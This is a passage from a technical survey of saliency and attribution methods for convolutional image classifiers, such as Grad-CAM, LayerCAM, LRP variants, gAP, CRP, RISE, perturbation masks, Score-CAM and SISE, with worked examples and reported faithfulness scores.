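For a network like ResNet-50, the derivative of $s_c$ with respect to $A_k(i,j)$ is $v_{c,k}/N$ at every position, and so is its average. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor, except that its ReLU removes positions that count against the class. VGG-16 has fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the scores, so the derivative varies with position and from image to image, and Grad-CAM no longer divides the score exactly among positions.

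### Why one weight per channel fails at shallow layers

The Grad-CAM formula can be applied to any layer, but in practice the heatmaps get worse at earlier layers, even though their larger grids could produce sharper ones. The formula gives each channel one weight for all positions, which suits a channel near the output that may respond almost only to dogs' heads. A vertical-edge channel in an early layer responds to both the dog's leg and the fence behind it. Later layers may use the leg as evidence for "dog" and the fence as evidence against, so one weight can't suit both positions.

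Take one channel with two positions, activations $(2, 2)$ and gradients $(+1, -1)$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0, so its map is $(0, 0)$ and the channel disappears from the explanation. LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LayerCAM*, developed for this problem, weights each position by its own gradient if that is positive and by zero otherwise:

$$L_c(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \max\Big(0,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\Big)\,A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

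In the example this gives $(2, 0)$, which keeps the leg and drops the fence.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) compares this formula with that of HiResCAM, which multiplies activations by gradients without first removing negative gradients. The two methods agree in the example but differ once several channels overlap. Suppose a second channel has activation 3 and gradient −1 at the leg. HiResCAM adds 2 and −3 there, and the final ReLU sets the sum to 0, whereas LayerCAM still shows 2. LayerCAM therefore marks positions with some evidence for the class, even where other channels outweigh it.

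Jiang and colleagues apply LayerCAM to several layers of the same network and merge the resulting maps. The maps from deep layers locate the object roughly, and those from shallow layers add fine detail. The researchers wanted to find and outline objects with networks trained only on image labels, so they judged the merged map largely by how well it covers the object. A map can cover the object well without being faithful, since the network may rely on only a small part of the object.

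Even when each position has its own weight, noise remains a problem. The gradient becomes erratic as it passes back through many ReLU layers, so neighbouring positions or slightly different images can have very different gradients. *Poly-CAM* (2022) avoids this noise by combining maps from several layers without using gradients. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. In the last layer group of ResNet-50, the three channels that Grad-CAM weights most heavily all highlight the fish. One group earlier, the weights are noisy and nearly equal, and even the top channel does not highlight the fish.

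### Passing relevance from layer to layer

Lee and colleagues replaced the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015. LRP treats the class score as a quantity to hand back through the network. The chosen class starts with a relevance equal to its score and every other class with zero. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units below according to what they contributed to its activation. A common version, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions:

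$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}^+$ is its weight to unit $j$ above if positive and zero otherwise, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$.

Suppose a unit has relevance 6 and three inputs whose weighted activations are 2, 4 and −3. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the positive contributions, which add up to 6, gives the inputs 2, 4 and 0. The more general $\alpha\beta$ rule divides the relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, then multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $-\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the inputs receive 4, 8 and −6. Under both rules the inputs' shares add up to 6, and the pixels' relevances add up to the class score, apart from shares that go to constants in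 the network. But the first input receives 2 under one rule and 4 under the other, so conserving the total does not determine how much relevance each pixel should receive.

A serious weakness of the $z^+$ rule is that its heatmaps can barely differ between classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the rule to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each image, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" and "elephant" maps each showed both animals.

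Gu and colleagues trace this to the forward pass. A unit that the ReLU has set to zero receives no relevance because it contributes nothing, and a max-pooling layer returns relevance only to the cell that held the largest value. Which units are zero and which cells hold the largest values depend on the image, not on the class being explained. The same units therefore receive relevance whichever class the calculation starts from, and the amounts differ only slightly. This account explains the matching outlines better than the similar amounts, but mathematicians have since proved that the results of some backward rules depend very little on the later layers, where the classes differ most.

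### Explaining one class against another

Gu and colleagues' remedy is to subtract. Contrastive LRP computes the relevance $R$ for the target class and a second map $R_{\text{dual}}$ for everything else, and keeps the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

To obtain the second map, they either spread the target's score evenly over all other classes before passing it back or reverse the signs of the target's weights in the last layer. Anything the two maps share cancels out. For the photograph of the zebra and the elephant, the resulting map for each animal showed only that animal.

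They also covered the highest point of each map with a 9 by 9 patch of average pixels and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. On AlexNet the average fall was 0.16 for plain LRP and 0.21 for the contrastive form that spreads the score over other classes. On VGG-16 the figures were 0.37 and 0.38. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient method whose maps also look alike for different classes, produced the largest fall on VGG-16, 0.45. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether a map separates classes. It tracks only the correct class's score, and hiding the most conspicuous part of an object can lower the scores of similar classes too.

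Comparing classes is also necessary because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows how this affects a heatmap. Adding 10 to the grass channel's weight for every class raises all scores equally, so the predictions stay the same, but the CAM for "cow" now has high values wherever there is grass. The difference between the cow map and the sheep map does not change, because the added amount cancels.

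Such shifts are less of a danger in ordinary networks than the example suggests. The derivatives of the usual loss with respect to the class scores sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a channel's weights over all classes. If that sum starts near zero, it stays there, and the CAM for a class roughly compares that class with the average of all classes. Oh and Noh train a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and use it to draw the maps. On photographs of 200 bird species, this considerably improved a common faithfulness score for ResNet-50. But the new maps describe the second output layer, which did not make the original decision.

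A comparison with the average class says little about two similar species. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, give the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM highlights the body for either species, because a blue body raises both scores. Finer-CAM takes the gradient of a difference between scores, which amounts to subtracting channel weights:

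$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d,$$

where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. The method needs no photograph of a grandala, only the network's weights for that class.

In the pasture example, suppose "sheep" has a weight of 0.5 on the grass channel and 0 on the face channel. The plain map for "cow" is 2 at the pasture and 3 at the head. With $\gamma = 1$, the grass channel's weight becomes 0, so the map drops to 0 at the pasture and stays 3 at the head. Zhang and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.6$ by default, which leaves 0.8 at the pasture. They also average over the three most similar classes.

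To test the maps, they covered the top 5% of pixels and measured how much further the probability of the correct class fell than that of its closest rival. On a collection of 525 bird species, the extra fall was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM. On car models, it was 0.055 and 0.060. These gains are modest, but this test, unlike Gu and colleagues' patch test, specifically measures how well a method finds features that distinguish one class from another.

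Subtraction can also remove too much. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2024), in *Empowering CAM-based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, kept the half of each image that a method marked as most important, blurred the rest, and measured the average percentage drop in the class's probability. A smaller drop means that the method kept more of what the network needed. The drop was 25.5% for plain LRP and 30.6% for contrastive LRP, even though contrastive LRP put 60% of its relevance inside the box around the object, compared with 48% for plain LRP. Qiu and colleagues explain this combination by noting that contrastive LRP often deletes important parts of the object. A feature shared by terriers and spaniels does not help to tell them apart, but the network still needs it to rule out unrelated classes such as teapots.

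### Sharper maps from shallow layers

Relevance-CAM uses contrastive LRP to weight channels. It passes relevance down to the chosen layer, adds up each channel's relevance over all positions, and uses the total as that channel's weight:

$$L_c(i,j) = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{u,v} R_k^c(u,v)\Big)\,A_k(i,j).$$

Lee and colleagues compared layers of ResNet-50, whose convolutional layers come in four groups, numbered 1 to 4 from the input. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured the overlap between each heatmap and a box around the object, where 1 is a perfect match.

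| Layer group | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 4 (last) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Score-CAM weights each channel by using it as a mask on the image instead of taking a gradient. All three methods tie at the last group and differ more towards the input. Lee and colleagues also kept only the top half of the pixels, as Qiu and colleagues later did. With Relevance-CAM, the class probability fell by 21.5% for group 4 and 39.0% for group 2. Lee and colleagues describe that difference as small, though the drop nearly doubles. In VGG-16, the drop rose from 22.4% at the last pooling layer to 72.3% at the third pooling layer.

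Qiu and colleagues' method, FG-CAM, avoids applying CAM to shallow layers. It multiplies each channel of the last convolutional layer by its Grad-CAM weight, passes the results down with the $z^+$ rule to whichever layer has the desired resolution, and only then adds up the channels. The table shows the average drop in probability (lower is better) for three pooling layers of VGG-16, again on 2,000 photographs.

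| Method | Fourth pooling layer | Third | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5% | 72.9% | 83.8% |
| Score-CAM | 32.6% | 51.2% | 57.1% |
| LayerCAM | 24.3% | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights | 18.7% | 19.6% | 19.7% |

LayerCAM solves most of the problem and FG-CAM nearly all of it, but the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. For Grad-CAM at the third pooling layer of VGG-16, Lee and colleagues report a drop of 85.4%, while Qiu and colleagues report 72.9%. The result therefore depends on details of the test, probably including what replaces the missing pixels.

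FG-CAM can also continue down to the pixels, where its average drop is 16.8%, compared with 25.5% for LRP. Both methods use the same rules below the last convolutional layer, so the difference must come from what they pass down from that layer. By that point, LRP has sent the score through VGG-16's fully connected layers with the $z^+$ rule, which ignores every negative weight. FG-CAM starts from Grad-CAM's weights, which keep their signs. This suggests that LRP loses much of its information about the class near the top of the network.

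### What a heatmap at a shallow layer can show

Lee and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from their maps, that shallow layers extract class-specific features. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM separates the two animals even in group 1 of ResNet-50. Lee and colleagues anticipate the objection that the backward pass brings in information from later layers, and reply that it supplies only one number per channel, so the shape of the map must come from the shallow activations. If the layer detected only general features such as edges and textures, they argue, no channel would pick out one animal, and no choice of weights could produce separate maps.

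The reply is right about the shape but not about general features. Suppose a shallow layer has a channel for stripes, with activation 5 on the zebra and 0 on the elephant, and a channel for smooth grey surfaces, with activations 0 and 5. For "zebra" the later layers give the channels weights of 1 and 0, and for "elephant" 0 and 1. The "zebra" map is then $(5, 0)$ and the "elephant" map is $(0, 5)$, so two texture channels are enough to separate the animals perfectly. The stripe channel would respond just as strongly to a striped deckchair. The link between stripes and "zebra" is in the later layers, which determine the weights.

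The size of the receptive field makes this reading more likely. By the formula given earlier, a position at the end of group 1 in ResNet-50 depends on a square 35 pixels wide, which in most photographs holds a patch of hide but not a whole zebra. Relevance-CAM also computes new weights for each image, so a channel gets a large weight if its activity contributed to the class score for that image, even if it responds to something else in another. Lee and colleagues' photograph of a magpie shows the same effect. In groups 3 and 4 the map covers only the bird, in group 2 it begins to include the rod beside it, and in group 1 it covers both. Lee and colleagues suggest that the shallow layer treats magpie and rod as one class because magpies often sit on branches. A simpler explanation is that channels for edges or contrast respond to both.

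FG-CAM is a more direct counterexample. Its maps at the second pooling layer are almost as good as those at the fourth, yet all its information about the class comes from the last convolutional layer and the weights above it. The shallow layers only determine how detailed the map can be. A method can therefore produce a good class-specific map at a shallow layer even if that layer has no class-specific features.

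This does not prove that ResNet-50 has no such features in its early layers. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) also argues that shallow layers hold semantic information, but that noise in the gradients hides it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to study the channel without help from the layers above it. They could fix its weight once and check whether it picks out zebras among thousands of other photographs, or train a separate classifier on the shallow layer alone. Doimo and colleagues came closest to such a test when they found that images in ResNet-152 group by class only in the last layers. However, a few class-specific channels could exist earlier without affecting their measurements much.

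### Following one decision down through the layers

A set of heatmaps, one per layer, does not show which shallow features support which deep ones. Cheng and colleagues' method, gradient-based activation propagation (gAP), tries to recover these links. It treats any strong activation as a small decision of its own and asks which features in the layer below produced it. For a unit with activation $F$, the contribution of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ below is the gradient times the activation:

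$$C_k(i,j) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\,A_k(i,j).$$

If $F$ is a class score and the layer below is the last convolutional layer, adding these maps over all channels gives CAM. gAP keeps the maps separate and ranks the channels by the average of each map over its positions. In each of the top three channels, it finds the position that contributes most and explains the activation there in the same way.

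Cheng and colleagues applied this to a VGG-16 that recognised a person in a photograph, tracing the decision back through the last convolutional layer of each of the network's five stages. In conv5_3, the last of these layers, the top three channels were 389, 277 and 259. One path led from the "person" score to channel 277 in conv5_3, then to channel 255 in conv4_3, 216 in conv3_3 and 127 in conv2_2. They interpret the evidence near the top as a face and a hand, the evidence for the face as an eye, a nose and a lower jaw, and the lowest features as edges and blobs.

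This looks very much like a compositional hierarchy, so the accuracy of the links matters. Cheng and colleagues compared the contributions calculated by gAP with the change in the higher-layer activation when they replaced one channel at a time with its average value. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.985 for the step from the class score to conv5_3, and it fell gradually to 0.895 for the step from conv2_2 to conv1_2. When they ranked channels by average gradient alone, as Grad-CAM does for its weights, the correlations were only between 0.42 and 0.62. The gradient alone is not enough to determine a channel's contribution, because a channel with a large gradient but no activation contributes nothing.

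Each correlation tests a single step, but the explanation of "person" by edges links five steps. The printed tree also keeps only three channels at each branch, whereas Cheng and colleagues needed the top 16 to reproduce the full network's predictions on almost all images. The tree of face, eye and edge therefore shows only some of a much denser set of connections, and it cannot show that a few simpler features are enough to account for each feature above them.

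gAP can still locate the cause of an error. The same kind of network classified a photograph of a dog as a cat with 99% probability. gAP attributed 32.3% of the cat score to channel 328 in conv5_3 and traced that mainly to channel 330 in conv4_3, which was active at the dog's ear. The image patches that activate channel 330 most show cats' ears. Cheng and colleagues confirmed the attribution by covering the dog's ear, after which the network classified the photograph as a dog with 65% probability.

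*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) traces channels with LRP instead. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) runs the ordinary backward pass down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but one channel there to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the image contributed to the class score through that channel, and its sum is the channel's share of the score. Repeating the procedure at a lower layer shows which channels fed the first.

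For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlights mainly the head. CRP separates a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel at the head from two "dots" channels on the body, and the dotted texture contributes most. The researchers named the channels themselves, based on example images. They chose images in which the channel has the most relevance for a class, not the highest activation, because a channel can be very active without affecting the result. A feature that is relevant to one class doesn't necessarily distinguish that class from others. The "black eyes" channel also responds to cats and dogs and may well raise their scores too.

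Achtibat and colleagues also trace a decision for "bee eater", a colourful bird, in VGG-16. Much of the score passes through channel 102 of conv5_3, which responds to animals on branches. In the two layers below, the most relevant channels respond to horizontal wood, knobby brown surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. On this photograph, channel 102 combined plumage with a perch, so part of the evidence for the bird came from the branch. This combination is specific to the decision, since on another photograph channel 102 might draw on different channels, for example one for fur instead of feathers.

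CRP is now used outside image recognition. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network that takes genetic sequences as input, to find which bases contribute to a cell type's score through a given unit.

### Evidence that cancels, and paths behind the map

Both gAP and CRP rely on the assumptions that a channel is a sensible piece of an explanation and that the important pieces are those with large contributions. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) challenges both assumptions. It introduces a method for turning a single deep channel back into a picture. The method feeds the channel's activations backward through the derivatives of the already trained network and rescales the signal at several points. Only the rescaling is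 trained, to make the channels' pictures add up to the original photograph when each is weighted by how active its channel is.

Shu found that nearly every deep channel retains the whole scene. He then combined the channels' pictures using the class weights. The channels with positive weights together showed both the object and the background, and so did the channels with negative weights. Only the sum of the two groups was concentrated on the object. This held for four convolutional networks, from ResNet-18 to ConvNeXt-Base, on photographs of birds and pets.

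His explanation is that each channel's picture $V_k$ consists of a shared scene $B$ and a remainder $\delta_k$ of its own, $V_k = C_k B + \delta_k$. The picture for class $c$ is then

$$\sum_k v_{c,k} V_k = B\sum_k v_{c,k} C_k + \sum_k v_{c,k}\,\delta_k .$$

If the positive and negative weights in the first sum nearly balance, the scene shared by the channels' pictures disappears and their differences remain. For example, suppose two channels have pictures with brightness $(10, 12)$ and $(10, 8)$ for background and bird, and weights of +1 and −1. Each picture contains both the background and the bird, but the weighted sum is $(0, 4)$, which contains only the bird.

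If class evidence arises this way, a list of the top three positive channels is a poor summary. When one channel adds 10 to a score and another subtracts 9, the difference matters most, but the $z^+$ rule ignores the subtraction. The shared scene may, however, come partly from Shu's method. Any signal sent backward passes through the same ReLU and pooling patterns, which, as Gu and colleagues pointed out, carry the outlines of the image whatever the starting point. The training also rewards small random groups of channels for reproducing the whole photograph. Shu shows that untrained rescaling gives poor reconstructions, so the procedure does not produce the scene automatically. But when he added a mild penalty for spread-out pictures, the pictures became more concentrated and reconstructed the photograph about as well, so the training objective partly determines how much of the scene each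 channel appears to hold.

An experiment on the network supports a weaker version of the claim. Shu ranked channels by how much of their picture fell on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70% of the channels and measured the network's average probability for "Birman" on other photographs of the breed. The average was 0.61 when he removed the tail channels first, 0.88 when he removed them last, and 0.83 when he removed channels in random order. The pictures therefore contain information about which channels matter, at least for this breed. In a vision transformer, the sum of positive and negative parts was no more concentrated on the object than the parts were.

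*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) raises a different problem. A heatmap shows where relevance ends up but not how it got there. The paper describes backward attribution as a game in which two players start at the class score and move through the network towards the pixels. At each unit, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or continue, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. When both play optimally, their moves define a distribution over paths, and adding up the signed weight of the paths that reach each pixel gives the heatmap. One set of rules gives exactly the gradient, and another gives LRP with the $\alpha\beta$ rule.

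This makes it possible to compare two calculations by their paths, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no path in common. The researchers compared trained networks with copies whose weights they had randomised. Across images, the distance between the paths was almost unrelated to the similarity of the heatmaps, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19 in absolute value. Two networks can thus produce similar heatmaps for a photograph through quite different paths, so even a faithful map of the pixels would not show which hierarchy of features led to the score.

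The paths also depend on the rules of the game, and the paper acknowledges that a network's architecture does not determine a unique game. Changing the rules gives new attribution methods. One of them placed more of its attribution on the object than any older method in the comparison, scoring 0.685 on VGG-16 against 0.613 for the best LRP variant. But when the researchers altered pixels in order of importance and measured the network's output, the older LRP rules were better at finding the pixels on which the decision depended.

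## Changing the image: occlusion, masks and masks taken from several layers

Covering part of an image and running the network again directly measures that part's effect on the class score. The result can disagree with a backward calculation, since a gradient only describes very small changes. Suppose $h$, the strength of the evidence for a cow's head, is 3, and the "cow" score is $\min(1, h)$. Slightly weaker evidence would leave the score at 1, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times activation is also 0 for the head. Covering the head reduces $h$ to 0 and the score from 1 to 0.

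### Sliding a grey patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. If $x_{\setminus P}$ is the image $x$ with patch $P$ covered, the effect of the patch on class $c$ is

$$R_c(P) = s_c(x) - s_c(x_{\setminus P}).$$

The patch supported the class if the value is positive and counted against it if the value is negative. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class, which also depends on the scores of the other classes.

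In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. In a third photograph, the most active map responded to faces, but the prediction depended on an Afghan hound. These are only three photographs, but two of them show that the most active feature map need not be the one that matters most for the class.

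An occlusion map depends on the size of the patch. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered one photograph with patches of several sizes, and the map highlighted mainly the main subject only when the patches were large. This can happen when an image contains two features that are each enough for recognition and a small patch hides only one of them.

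Ancona and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing the sum of the attributions of $n$ pixels with the change in the score when all $n$ are removed together. Covering one pixel at a time gives a perfect match for $n = 1$ by construction, but in all their experiments the match worsened as $n$ grew. They also proved that none of the five methods they studied can match for every $n$ unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per pixel cannot describe how pixels affect the score in combination.

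### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered many parts of the image at once, in random combinations. Their method works in four steps:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset, which gives a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1.
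3. Multiply the image by the mask, so that hidden areas turn black, and record the class probability.
4. Repeat this with thousands of masks, and average the masks, weighted by the probabilities.

In symbols, the importance of pixel $u$ is

$$S_c(u) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m(u)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_c(x \odot m_i)\, m_i(u),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[m(u)]$ is the average mask value at $u$. For masks of zeros and ones, this estimates the average probability over all masks that keep the pixel.

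Suppose the probability of "cow" is 0.9 when the head and the pasture are both visible, 0.8 with only the head, 0.3 with only the pasture and 0.1 with neither. The head's importance is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85, and the pasture's is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.6. A patch of sky that has no effect gets the average of all four cases, 0.525. Because even an irrelevant pixel has a value well above zero, only differences between pixels are meaningful.

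The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks and avoids scattered single-pixel changes, which can alter a network's output drastically. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, possibly because few sheep in the training data were black.

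### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues also used masking to compare heatmaps. To compute the deletion score, they replaced pixels in the original image with a constant value, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better. To compute the insertion score, they started from a blurred copy and restored the sharp pixels in the same order. This score is the area under the corresponding curve, and higher is better.

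For a small example, divide an image into four equal regions. Suppose that removing them in the heatmap's order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The area consists of four strips of width 0.25, each as high as the average of its two ends:

$$0.25 \times (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.2375.$$

A worse heatmap that ranks the important regions lower might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, with a deletion score of 0.5125. The first heatmap has an insertion score of 0.6875 if restoring the regions in its order gives 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9.

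The table shows Petsiuk and colleagues' results on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Their sliding patch was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

Grad-CAM needs only a single backward pass, yet it does better than the sliding patch on both the deletion and insertion scores, so measuring the effect of hiding part of an image does not guarantee a better ranking of pixels. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do well on deletion because they quickly remove the decisive pixels, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they also restore secondary evidence. The paper uses this to explain why RISE leads on insertion and its own method leads on deletion. These results do not show whether either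 score measures faithfulness.

### Searching for the smallest decisive region

Instead of averaging over many masks, researchers can search for the best one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Their mask has a value for each pixel, from 1 (unchanged) to 0 (fully blurred), and gradient descent adjusts these values to minimise

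$$\lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + p_c(x_m),$$

where $x_m$ is the image after blurring. The first term penalises the size of the blurred region, and the second is the probability that remains. They also considered the opposite problem, which is to find the smallest region that preserves the prediction on its own.

These two problems can have different answers. If a network needs both an ear and a muzzle to make a prediction, blurring either one destroys the prediction, but preserving the prediction requires leaving both visible. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion masks were generally sparser for this reason. The reverse holds if either part is enough.

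One of Fong and Vedaldi's examples shows why it is useful to check a heatmap by changing the image. A backward method had highlighted the rear bumper of a truck. When they perturbed a box around the bumper, the probability of the truck's class rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

The search can also find masks that exploit quirks of the network. One mask consisted of intricate swirls along the rim of a cup in a photograph. Another added sharp shapes to the sky in a photograph of a pole and left the pole unchanged. In both cases the object was still visible, but the network no longer recognised it. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by optimising a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarging it, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and shifting the image slightly at random during the search.

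Another difficulty is that $\lambda$ has no natural value, and different choices give different masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fixed the area in advance. They searched for the mask that keeps a fraction $a$ of the image and gives the highest class score:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \sum_u m(u) = aN} s_c(x_m),$$

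where $N$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks.

To enforce the target area, they sort the mask's values and penalise their squared distance from a list of $(1-a)N$ zeros followed by $aN$ ones, where $N$ is the number of pixels and $a$ is the target area as a fraction of the image. For example, suppose a four-pixel mask has the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the target area is one half. The sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the target list is 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. The penalty pushes the two smallest values towards 0 and the two largest towards 1, so the resulting mask is nearly binary.

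Building the mask out of rounded bumps makes it smooth. Each pixel takes the largest value that any nearby bump gives it. Ordinary smoothing takes an average, which would reduce an isolated 1 and leave that pixel partly blurred.

Fong and colleagues then repeated the search for areas from 5% to 80% of the image. At 5%, the masks for VGG-16 kept the most distinctive parts, such as an elephant's tusk or the fretboard of a banjo. At 20%, they showed more complete objects. In one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher class score than the whole photograph. The blurred remainder may have contained evidence against "porcupine", though a search for the highest score can also find a mask that raises the score through a quirk of the network. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew, up to the smallest area that matched the original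 score. The same search can select channels instead of pixels.

Fong and colleagues maximise the score of one class without comparing it with others, so a mask for "terrier" can keep features that don't distinguish terriers from other classes.

Recent methods search over regions instead of adjusting pixel values. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a greedy method that divides the image into 64 regions and repeatedly adds the region that raises the class probability most. A greedy search can miss two regions that are useful only together. The paper's method, TRACE, first samples fixed-size sets of regions and keeps those with the highest class probabilities. It then samples the regions in those sets more often, and after several rounds the greedy search starts from the best set.

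On one set of ImageNet photographs, TRACE raised the insertion score of ResNet-101 from 0.841 to 0.848, using about 3,700 forward passes per image instead of 4,100, but the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. For CLIP RN101, a ResNet trained to match photographs with captions, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. The better insertion scores are expected, because the search maximises the probability when only the chosen regions are visible, which is nearly what insertion measures. The worse deletion scores show that a set of regions can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it.

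### Masks from the network's own feature maps

A network's feature maps already mark regions of the image, so they can replace random or optimised masks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, enlarge each channel of the last convolutional layer to the size of the image and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1. They multiply the image by this mask $H_k$ and use the resulting probability, minus that of a baseline image $x_b$, to weight the channel:

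$$\alpha_k^c = p_c(x \odot H_k) - p_c(x_b).$$

Their algorithm also normalises these weights across the channels. The heatmap then combines the channels as in Grad-CAM.

For one photograph shown by Wang and colleagues, Grad-CAM gave three channels weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When the researchers used each channel as a mask, the one with the highest weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the class score least. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, they kept only the half of each image that a heatmap ranked highest. The class probability fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM's heatmaps and 47.8% with Grad-CAM's.

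For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Score-CAM's "cat" map covered both animals when the weights came from the raw "cat" score, but only the cat when they came from the softmax probability. Unlike the raw score, the probability depends on how the "cat" score compares with the scores of the other classes.

A Score-CAM weight does not measure what the channel itself contributes. A mask from a fur channel keeps everything at the positions where fur occurs, including the animal's outline and colour. If a fur channel and a stripe channel are active at the same positions, they produce the same mask and receive the same weight, even if the later layers use only the stripe channel.

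Score-CAM usually takes its masks from one layer. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, introduced SISE, which uses the last layer of every convolutional block, just before the grid shrinks. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Collect all the feature maps at these layers. ResNet-50 has 3,904 of them.
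2. For each map, add up the derivatives of the class output over all positions, and discard the map if the sum is zero or negative. About 1,900 maps remain.
3. Enlarge each remaining map to the size of the image and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the image by each mask and record the class output. For each block, average the masks weighted by these outputs, after dividing each mask by the sum of its values so that large masks do not dominate.
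5. Fuse the blocks from first to last. Add the map of the next block to the running result, then set to zero every position where the next block's own map falls below an automatic threshold.

Suppose an early block gives values of 0.8 at a dog's leg and 0.9 at a fence, and the next block gives 0.7 and 0.1. The sums are 1.5 and 1.0. If only the leg passes the threshold, the result is 1.5 and 0. Early blocks can therefore add detail only where later blocks also give high values. A sharp SISE map is not evidence that the early layers contain class-specific features, for much the same reason as with FG-CAM.

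The second step shares Grad-CAM's weakness at shallow layers, since SISE discards a channel whose positive and negative derivatives cancel out.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues compared methods on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test photographs, which contain 20 kinds of object. They kept the top 15% of pixels and measured the average drop in the class output. They also measured how much of each heatmap fell on the labelled object.

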